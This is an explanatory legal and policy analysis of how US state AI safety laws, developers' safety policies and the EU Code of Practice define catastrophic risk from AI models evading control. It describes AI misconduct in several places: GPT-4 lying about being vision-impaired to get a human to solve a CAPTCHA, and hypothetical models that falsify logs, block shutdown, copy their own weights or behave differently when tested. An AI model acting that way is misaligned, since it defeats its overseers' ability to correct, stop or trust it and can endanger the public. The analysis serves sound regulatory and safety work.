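# Loss-of-control harms without a human misuser in legal definitions of catastrophic AI risk

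## Catastrophic risk laws, developers' thresholds and the human misuser

Laws in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk from advanced AI, broadly, as a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from certain listed kinds of conduct by an AI model. One of these is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. AI safety researchers use a related term, loss of control, for a situation in which the people responsible for a model can no longer reliably direct, change or stop it. Harm from loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it.

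Companies that build advanced models also publish their own safety policies, which set the levels of ability they regard as dangerous. Many of these levels are misuse thresholds, which depend on how much a model would help a misuse actor, meaning a person or group who intends harm and uses a model to cause it. Misuse thresholds suit weapons and cybercrime, where somebody has to want the attack. It is much less clear how they could apply to a model that causes harm when no one is using it to do so.

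### Terms in the California law

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, defines a foundation model as a general-purpose AI model that learns from a broad set of data and adapts to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to. The act's heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

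Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the filters and account checks that the developer puts around its own product. Thieves, and in some scenarios the model itself, might therefore try to get the weights out of the developer's systems.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk has two halves. One is a severity floor: a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The other half is a list of three pathways, and the harm has to arise through one of them:

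- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight (the autonomous-conduct pathway).
- The model evades the control of its developer or user (the evasion pathway).

The definition excludes a model that escapes its developer's control without causing harm on this scale, and a billion-dollar loss that arises in a way not listed. Only the weapons pathway presupposes another party, since the model has to be helping someone. The conduct in the autonomous-conduct pathway can occur with or without a criminal setting it off, and the evasion pathway requires no bad intentions on anyone's part. California's legislators evidently meant to cover harms both with and without a human misuser,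 because their findings at the head of the act attribute catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks.

### Safety policies and capability thresholds

A safety policy is a public document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer judges that its existing protections would no longer be enough. The developer compares the results of its tests, called evaluations, with the threshold and adds safeguards when a model reaches or approaches it. The safeguards range from tighter security around the weights to filters on what the model will answer. Some developers also commit to halting a release, or even development, if they cannot put the safeguards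 in place in time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few companies also had categories that do not require a human misuser. Google DeepMind listed misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend), while Naver and xAI listed loss of control. Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and G42's covered only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

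SB 53 builds on this practice. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. How well the thresholds cover the three pathways therefore depends on which ones each developer chooses and how it words them.

### The four parts of a misuse threshold

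Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 3.4 (2026), effective July 8, 2026, contains a table that pairs each capability threshold with Anthropic's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely than the state laws do, and generally for graver dangers, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

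The first two rows of the table concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering weapons that already exist in some form ("non-novel") and the other covering new ones. Each row has the same four components: an actor, the actor's resources, a comparison with what the actor could do without the model, and a harm.

| Part | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team of the kind that real-world attackers could plausibly assemble |
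| Resources | Not specified | Ample: for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs |
| Comparison without the model | Implied by the phrase "significantly help" | The team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, say), with AI no better than the best of 2023 |
| Harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

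These definitions depend a good deal on who the actor is. For example, Microsoft's policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, defines its four risk levels partly by the skill of the person the model helps, so the level can change even when the weapon stays the same. A model is at the medium level if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat, high if it gives meaningful help to a moderately skilled person working on the same threat, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

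Developers also change which actors their thresholds describe. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. The current threshold describes a well-resourced team and does not mention states. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to better track the threat of concern.

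Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline can decide the result, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Uplift as arithmetic

The field's word for the help a model gives is uplift. For a single actor it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

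uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

The expected number of additional successes is the uplift per actor multiplied by the number of actors who try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people attempt an attack and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding unaided. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If a model raises each person's chance to 0.6%, an uplift of 0.5 percentage points, the expected number rises to 200 × 0.006 = 1.2, which is one more than without the model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 18% to about 70%.

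If a model instead raises the chance of success for each of ten well-resourced teams from 2% to 12%, again using invented figures, expected successes again rise from 0.2 to 1.2. But a capable team may be able to do far more damage per success than an individual with a bachelor's degree, which is a reason to have a separate threshold tied to a graver harm. Google DeepMind accounts for this in its wording by counting additional expected harm at severe scale, which in this example is the number of actors times the uplift times the harm from each success.

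The formula is an idealization. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, either through their products or by stealing the weights, but it does not quantify "significantly". It is also unclear whether to measure the increase as a difference or a ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 0.6% multiplies a person's chance of success by six. A rise from 20% to 20.5% adds the same number of expected successes per person, but most readers would probably consider it minor. A model could also lead more people to try, which would change the number of actors as well as their chances.

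The "without" term depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose rival models have already raised the chance in the first example from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a new model raises it to 0.6%. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points relative to everything available today, but 0.5 points relative to a fixed baseline from before any of these models existed. With a moving baseline, each developer in a long series could truthfully report a small increase while the total kept growing. OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline at least partly avoid this problem.

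SB 53 has a similar provision. A risk does not count under the act if it comes from information the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion does not apply merely because a rival chatbot gives the same answer.

### How developers estimate uplift

No one can run the experiment that the formula describes, so evaluators use substitutes. For the September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked outside experts to work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search, so the scale includes the "without the model" comparison. A score of 4 means rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert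 a meaningful amount of time. Two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests that such ratings are imprecise. None rated it at the world-leading level.

A second exercise was defensive. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a response to an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, which suggests that the model largely closed that gap in expertise. All five teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how a team would have done without it. The closest evidence is the opinion of seven of nine participants that the task would have been impossible without the model.

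Based on this and other evidence, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the non-novel weapons threshold because it could not confidently rule that out. It concluded that the model had not reached the novel weapons threshold, for reasons that included the model's weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside review of the novel weapons decision by MCNAIR pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human labor.

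Anthropic again found the novel weapons threshold uncrossed when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that result but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it. In the tests he quotes, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Days saved are a reasonable sign of uplift, but the developer itself judges how much they change somebody's chance of success. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, raises a similar concern about the wider policy and observes that the company's risk reports still largely rely on self-reporting.

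### When there is no misuse actor

All of this assumes that people are trying to cause harm. Without them, the number of actors in the formula is zero, so the additional expected successes are also zero, however capable the model is. The formula would give the same result for a harmless model as for one that was about to disable its developer's monitoring.

One might try to rescue it by counting the model as the actor. But then the "without the model" term loses its meaning, because without the model there is no actor whose chances one could compare. The subtraction drops out, and what remains is simply the probability that the model causes the harm. That probability has two factors:

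chance of harm = (chance that the model tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries)

The first factor reflects a model's propensity, or what it tends to do when it has the chance, and the second reflects its capability, or what it is able to do. "Tries" is shorthand here and doesn't imply consciousness or malice. A model that deletes a safety log because the log was slowing down its task would count as trying.

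Suppose a company runs a model on a million long tasks a year, the model tries to get around its controls in one task out of 100,000, and 1% of those attempts succeed. That makes ten attempts and 0.1 expected successes a year. A later model that is ten times as likely to succeed but only a tenth as likely to try would also produce 0.1 expected successes. An evaluator who tested only capability would report a tenfold increase in danger, while one who tested only propensity would report a tenfold improvement. In real cases, the attempts could also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weights and may share the same flaw.

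Capability and propensity require different tests. In parts of its weapons testing on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This is sensible for measuring capability, but an evaluator measuring propensity cannot remove the model's trained tendencies in the same way, because the test is meant to measure them. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

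Safeguards also differ between misuse and loss of control. Those against misuse largely screen people and requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company sells as two products. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Vetting customers makes sense when the customer is the danger, but it does little about any bad tendency in the underlying model, which both products would share. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), draws the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside it and whether it will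 hold the model back.

### Two substitutes for the misuse actor

Some developers have addressed harms without a human misuser by setting thresholds for what a model can do by itself, regardless of who set it going. OpenAI's highest biological and chemical level combines this approach with the older misuse threshold. A model reaches that level through misuse if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches it if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once it has the right equipment.

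OpenAI applied such a threshold in September 2026. *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "without a person guiding each step". A criminal could direct such a model, but the model could also do damage that nobody had asked for, so the announcement discusses both abuse by users and the alignment and monitoring of the model itself. These levels may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

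Thresholds for automated AI research also depend on what models can do themselves, though Anthropic's may be met by expectation alone. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the company declared its research threshold met on the basis of future models.

Measuring a model's abilities works best while they are low. If a model has almost no chance of succeeding at causing harm, the product of that chance and its propensity to try is close to zero, however high the propensity. Once the model passes the threshold, that argument no longer applies, and the measurement does not show whether the model would ever use the ability.

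The alternative is to treat the model as a possible adversary, much as a bank treats its employees when it designs its controls. Without suspecting anyone in particular, the bank considers what a dishonest employee could get away with, then how likely dishonesty is and whether someone would notice. Google DeepMind takes this approach in its misalignment levels, as does Anthropic in the row of its policy on models that could sabotage the work of those who rely on them.

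In the August report, Anthropic argues separately that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which concerns the first factor in the product, and that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which concerns the second. It also claims that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. For unknown pervasive misalignment, however, it rates mitigation of a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely", so much of the argument for that case depends on the model's propensities, which are harder to test than its capabilities.

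## What US state laws mean by a model "evading control"

The evasion pathway in California's SB 53 reads, "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The act defines "frontier developer" but not "evading", "user" or, in this sense, "control". It also leaves "foreseeable", "material" and "single incident" undefined. Readers therefore have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, the earlier drafts and the legislature's stated aims. In AGORA's copy, a clause near the end of the act directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors the broader reading wherever the wording supports two.

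### The California definition, phrase by phrase

A risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material". Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position could have anticipated that kind of harm, even without predicting exactly how it would happen. Developers would struggle to argue that loss of control is unforeseeable, since several of their own safety policies include plans for it. "Material" usually means important enough to affect a decision, and the act sets no probability threshold. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model will escape its control and do $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. A regulator considering the people who would bear the loss might still call the risk material, and the act doesn't resolve the disagreement.

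The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This covers models the developer never released, because developing, storing or using a model counts as well as deploying it. The model doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. If a model that has evaded control shuts down a badly maintained power grid, both the model and the poor maintenance could materially contribute to the resulting deaths.

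The harm must arise from a "single incident" involving a model that evades control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July, gives an earlier, broader wording: "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court could infer from this that they did not want separate events added together.

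The most difficult word is "evading," which ordinarily means getting around or away from something, often by stealth or trickery, and so may not describe a system that has merely broken. If a network fault disables a developer's off switch and the model continues its task, the developer has lost control. But the model did nothing to cause that, so on a narrow reading it has not evaded anything. On a broader reading, a model evades control whenever it operates outside the control of the people responsible for it. The legislature's findings favor the broader reading because they attribute catastrophic risk to malfunctions as well as malicious use.

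The same committee's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, from September, gives some support to each side. Its discussion of loss of control begins with a program for a boat-racing game that earned points by driving in circles and hitting other boats instead of finishing the race. It then describes models that got around human oversight, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which in one test claimed to be vision-impaired so that a human would solve an anti-robot puzzle for it. Of these two examples, only GPT-4's conduct is evasion in the everyday sense, so the committee apparently treated loss of control as wider than evasion. The act uses "evading" in its definition of catastrophic risk and "loss of control" in its list of incidents that developers must report.

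The July draft also listed evasion as one of four "dangerous capabilities" a model could have. Under the enacted text, the harm must arise from an incident in which a model actually evades control. A model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems and fails has therefore probably not evaded control, although the attempt would make a later success easier to foresee. Capabilities still matter for the thresholds in developers' frameworks.

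In September the committee still justified the list by saying that each item would previously have required expert-level knowledge. That is true of building a weapon or mounting a large cyberattack, where a model replaces a human expert. It makes little sense for evading a developer's control, which was never a task that human experts performed. The committee seems to have justified the whole list with a rationale that suits misuse.

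Finally, the model must evade the control of its "developer or user". The natural reading is that evading either one is enough. A developer and a user can want different things, so a model that obeys one may be evading the control of the other.

### How the wording developed

The California Legislature's first attempt at such a law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, contained no evasion pathway. It passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*, does mention "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" in explaining the need for oversight.

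SB 1047 dealt with the problem mainly through a test borrowed from criminal law. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Under this test, no one has to decide whether a model itself can commit a crime.

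The test is hard to apply because guilt usually depends on what the person knew or meant. Suppose a model deletes a hospital network's patient records while freeing up storage, and patients die. A human who did this would probably have committed a crime if they knew what the files were, but probably not if they reasonably mistook them for duplicates. Someone has to decide which of these cases the model's conduct resembles, and the test may not cover a model that causes harm by mistake.

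SB 1047 had two fallback provisions for such cases, a category for other grave harms of comparable severity and a list of reportable safety incidents. The list included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and the "escape" of model weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully.

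New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used the same human comparison. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a copy of the Assembly version, a critical harm could arise only through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition had no category for harm from a model that escaped control without such conduct. SB 53's evasion pathway covers that harm because it does not refer to crime.

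| Text | Minimum harm | Autonomous conduct | Evasion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or $500 million | Limited human oversight, and a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it | Not named in the definition of harm |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 or more people, or $1 billion | No meaningful human intervention, and the same broad class of crimes | Not named in the definition of harm |
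| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Limited human intervention, and extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony | A "dangerous capability" |
| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No meaningful human oversight, and either a cyberattack or murder, assault, extortion or theft | A kind of conduct |

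The final act lowered the July draft's casualty threshold, which widened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. The July draft covered a model that helped someone else carry out a cyberattack. The final act covers only cyberattacks that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a hacker closely directs may fall outside it. The list of crimes also shrank to four and does not include manslaughter, although SB 1047's reference to recklessness and gross negligence could have covered similar conduct. If a model kills many people by accident, the evasion pathway may be the only one that applies.

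In July 2025 the committee proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. This was much weaker than SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but the enacted law does not require even this disclosure.

### The New York and Illinois texts

Law firms' summaries of the New York act give different casualty thresholds and tests of autonomy. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) puts the threshold at more than 100 people and describes conduct with "limited human intervention". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives 100 or more people and "no meaningful human intervention", which matches the text of the original act. This difference in wording could decide a case, because a person who glances at a model's work once a day intervenes in a limited way, but perhaps not meaningfully.

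Both summaries are now out of date. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists an approval memo, dated December 19, 2025, for the original act. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one modeled closely on California's. The new article sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" and repeats the evasion pathway word for word.

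*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act has the same three pathways, floor and nine words on evasion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical", but its paraphrase adds fraud to the listed crimes. The statute lists theft, including theft by false pretense, but not fraud. The Illinois act and New York's amended act both take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's is in force in December 2026.

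Differences in the text around the definitions could affect how courts read "evading". New York's legislators copied California's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks but left out the words about malicious uses, malfunctions and loss of control. The Illinois act has no findings. A developer who argued that evasion requires trickery, and that a simple malfunction does not qualify, would therefore face less contrary legislative text in New York or Illinois than in California.

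### How evasion differs from autonomous conduct

The autonomous-conduct pathway depends on what the model did and whether anyone was meaningfully supervising it, while the evasion pathway depends on whether the model escaped from someone's control. What the model does after escaping does not have to resemble a crime.

A model can satisfy one without the other. Suppose an investment firm leaves a model running unattended with instructions to maximize returns, and the model tricks other firms into transferring $1.2 billion. This fits the autonomous-conduct pathway because nobody was supervising and a human who did the same would have committed theft by false pretense. But the firm could have stopped the model at any time, so the model has not obviously evaded control. In contrast, a model that manages a regional power grid might block its operator's attempts to switch it off and cause a blackout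 in which 60 people die. That model has evaded its user's control, even if a human who did the same would be guilty of something less than murder. A model that escapes and then attacks a hospital's computers could satisfy both.

A human wrongdoer may be present in either case. For example, a criminal could start a model on a cyberattack and then leave it alone for a week. The act does not specify whether the original instruction counts as meaningful human intervention. If it does, a criminal could take the attack out of the pathway just by giving a detailed order at the start, which seems odd. A more natural test is whether a person was overseeing the conduct as it happened.

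New York's amended act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. That would help a developer whose customer caused a disaster, but the disaster would still fall within the definition. The evasion pathway can therefore include deliberate misuse, which loss of control does not, but it may exclude simple malfunctions that loss of control covers, depending on what "evading" means.

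### Hard cases

Suppose a customer instructs a model to copy itself to a server its developer cannot reach, then uses the copy to do $1.5 billion of damage. The model has obeyed its user but evaded its developer. Evading either is enough, so the evasion pathway appears to apply even though the customer planned everything. The statute refers to what the model was doing, and here the model made the copy. That counts against an argument the developer might make, that the customer did the evading and the model was only a tool.

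The reverse case is a model that disobeys its user while following its developer's rules. Read literally, the definition might cover every refusal, because the user wanted one thing and the model did another. The severity floor excludes nearly all refusals, but a plant operator might order a model to vent a tank, the model might refuse because its developer's safety rules forbid releasing toxic gas, and the tank might explode and kill 60 people. A model that openly refuses has not "evaded" its user's control in the way it would have if it had falsely reported that the tank was venting. A court could reasonably treat the false report as evasion and attribute the open refusal to a bad safety rule.

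None of the three pathways seems to cover harm caused by mistaken instructions. For example, an engineer at a water company might mean to cut a chemical dose to a tenth but type a command that multiplies it by ten. If the model obeys and more than 50 people are seriously injured, it has not evaded anyone, and a human who made the same change in good faith would not be guilty of murder or assault. If the engineer notices the mistake and the model ignores an order to stop, the evasion pathway arguably applies, but only from that point.

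The committee's analyses illustrate loss of control with Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom ordered to fetch water keeps fetching it until the workshop floods. Because the broom is following its orders, the committee's own example would fall outside the pathway on a narrow reading of "evading".

If a thief steals a model's weights and runs them on private hardware, the model is out of the developer's control, but it may have done nothing except answer the thief's requests. It is unclear whether the thief counts as a "user". If so, the model is under its user's control but not its developer's. The better reading is probably that the thief, rather than the model, has evaded the developer. The other two pathways could still apply if the stolen model gives expert help with a weapon or carries out a cyberattack while the thief is away. But if the thief steers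 it through a cyberattack step by step, none of the three pathways clearly fits, however large the damage.

Harm can also accumulate, as it would if an escaped model stole $12,000 from each of 100,000 accounts, for a total of $1.2 billion. The act requires the harm to arise from a single incident, but not to happen all at once, so one could treat the escape as the incident and the thefts as its consequences. That argument is much weaker if thousands of copies running in different companies each go wrong separately because of the same flaw in the weights, since no single event connects the failures. The phrase "course of conduct" in the July draft would have made it easier to add such losses together. Without it, 60 deaths in 60 hospitals over a year may never count as one incident.

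### Incidents that developers must report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the same four kinds in almost the same words. California's legislators narrowed three of the four definitions between July and September 2025.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted laws |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something accesses, changes or takes the weights without authorization | Reportable in itself | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
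| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, with no separate requirement of death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit the behavior | The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

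A weights or loss-of-control incident is reportable under its own heading only if it results in at least one injury, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model, or the model copied them itself, the developer would not have to report a weights incident unless somebody later got hurt. The wording covers self-exfiltration because it does not specify who or what must take the weights.

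The committee explained in September that recent amendments had limited certain categories to those that "actually result in harm". In the same analysis, it said that reporting is meant to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The limit conflicts with that purpose, because an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of early warning regulators would want, and after the amendments only the deception category can capture one.

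Under the state laws, a model counts as evading control only if it deceives its developer, not just a customer, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count, but unexpected deception in an ordinary coding test might. The behavior must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the laws do not specify the baseline. A developer that had already rated a model as likely to deceive could therefore argue that a new example does not increase the risk. If that argument were accepted, developers with more pessimistic assessments would have fewer incidents to report.

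California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting at the latest when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records laws, though each state plans to publish regular anonymized summaries.

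Business groups objected that even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts. The objection is reasonable for loss of control, where an engineer may need weeks to work out whether a false log entry was deception or a bug. All three laws partly address it by letting developers amend a report later. Every frontier developer must report, but California and New York impose civil penalties only on large ones, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

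### A runaway model that costs $900 million

Suppose a model that manages data for several companies gets around its developer's controls, keeps running for two days and destroys records worth $900 million, but nobody is hurt. News reports put the cost at $1.4 billion by including a $500 million fall in the companies' share prices, but California and New York do not count lost equity value as property damage. The definition of property includes intangible property, so the records probably count. It is less certain whether revenue the companies lose while their systems are down would count.

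The damage was $100 million below the floor, but the model may still have posed a catastrophic risk, because the definition concerns what might have happened. Suppose that, before the event, the developer could have estimated a 1% chance per year of such an escape, and a 20% chance that the damage would then exceed $1 billion. The annual chance of a loss above the floor was 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%. If 0.2% is material, the model posed a catastrophic risk before it escaped, even though the actual damage was below the floor. A developer that keeps using the same model afterward will find it very hard to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

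Whether the developer has to report the event is a separate question:

- It is not a reportable weights incident, even if the model copied its weights, because nobody died or was injured.
- It is not a reportable loss-of-control incident, for the same reason.
- It may or may not be harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized. A strict reader would say that such a risk materializes only when the harm passes the floor. A more generous reader would say that the developer faced a risk of a billion-dollar escape, that the escape happened and that harm followed.
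- It is probably a deception incident if the model got past its controls by deceiving the developer, for example by falsifying logs. If the model simply exploited a gap in the controls, or the controls failed, it is not.

The developer's duty to report could therefore depend on a false log entry, or on how a court reads "materialization", and hardly at all on the $900 million. If the loss of control had caused one technician to break an arm, the event would have been reportable even without property damage.

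California's whistleblower protections are in a separate part of the law with its own definition of critical safety incident. Under that definition, an incident involving model weights can qualify through property damage alone. If the runaway model had copied its weights and the copy had destroyed the records, the event would be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, but the property damage would not make it one under the reporting rules. The difference has limited practical effect. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but they must still reasonably believe that their information shows either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

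### Models that developers use internally

A developer might use a model internally for months before releasing it, often with wide access to code and computing systems. The people instructing it are mostly employees, so a model that works around its supervisors is a larger part of the danger than misuse by outsiders. All three states require a large frontier developer's published framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". In Illinois this duty begins in January 2028. The laws define neither "circumventing" nor "evading", but this duty applies even if no harm has occurred.

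Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the change. These summaries could reveal an event like the $900 million escape even if no incident report was due, as long as the developer assessed the risk and included it.

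The committee gave two reasons for covering internal use: the most serious risks may appear well before release, and the law's public transparency reports cover only released models. It also quoted a working group Newsom convened after the veto, which warned that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behavior and get around their safety mechanisms.

The July draft would have made developers publish these internal assessments. Under the final act, the state receives only summaries and keeps them confidential. Industry groups opposed even this, arguing that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from the state. That concern is reasonable, since a description of how a model could defeat its developer's monitoring would be useful to an attacker. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer considered the right risks.

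The Illinois General Assembly addressed part of this problem. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the framework and disclosure duties, including those on internal use. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the published materials and any other materials it reasonably needs. However, each developer still decides what level of ability to circumvent oversight would count as dangerous.

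## Loss of control in the EU code and in proposed laws

Unlike the state laws, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control, in terms of what people can no longer do. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

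The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code and published the final version in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes a statement from the lead drafters that they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### The EU definition

Appendix 1 describes loss of control as the risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible origins: misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, a model's reasoning about itself, resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. The appendix states only that the risks "may" emerge from these, so a loss of control that began with an ordinary software fault should count too.

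The word "reliably" sets a fairly high standard, since an off switch that works nine times in ten would not meet it. The word "or" is less clear. A company might be unable to modify a model but still able to switch it off, and a strict reader could argue that humans have lost control only when all three abilities are gone. But under the code's own terms, readers should interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider (the EU's word for a developer) that can stop a model but not correct it has lost much of what the definition seems meant to protect, so losing one ability probably counts as loss of control.

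It is also unclear which humans have to lose the ability. If a thief copies a model's weights, or the developer publishes them for anyone to download, the developer can no longer change or stop the copies other people hold, but those people can. One could therefore argue that "humans" have not lost the ability. The state laws avoid this problem by naming the developer and the user.

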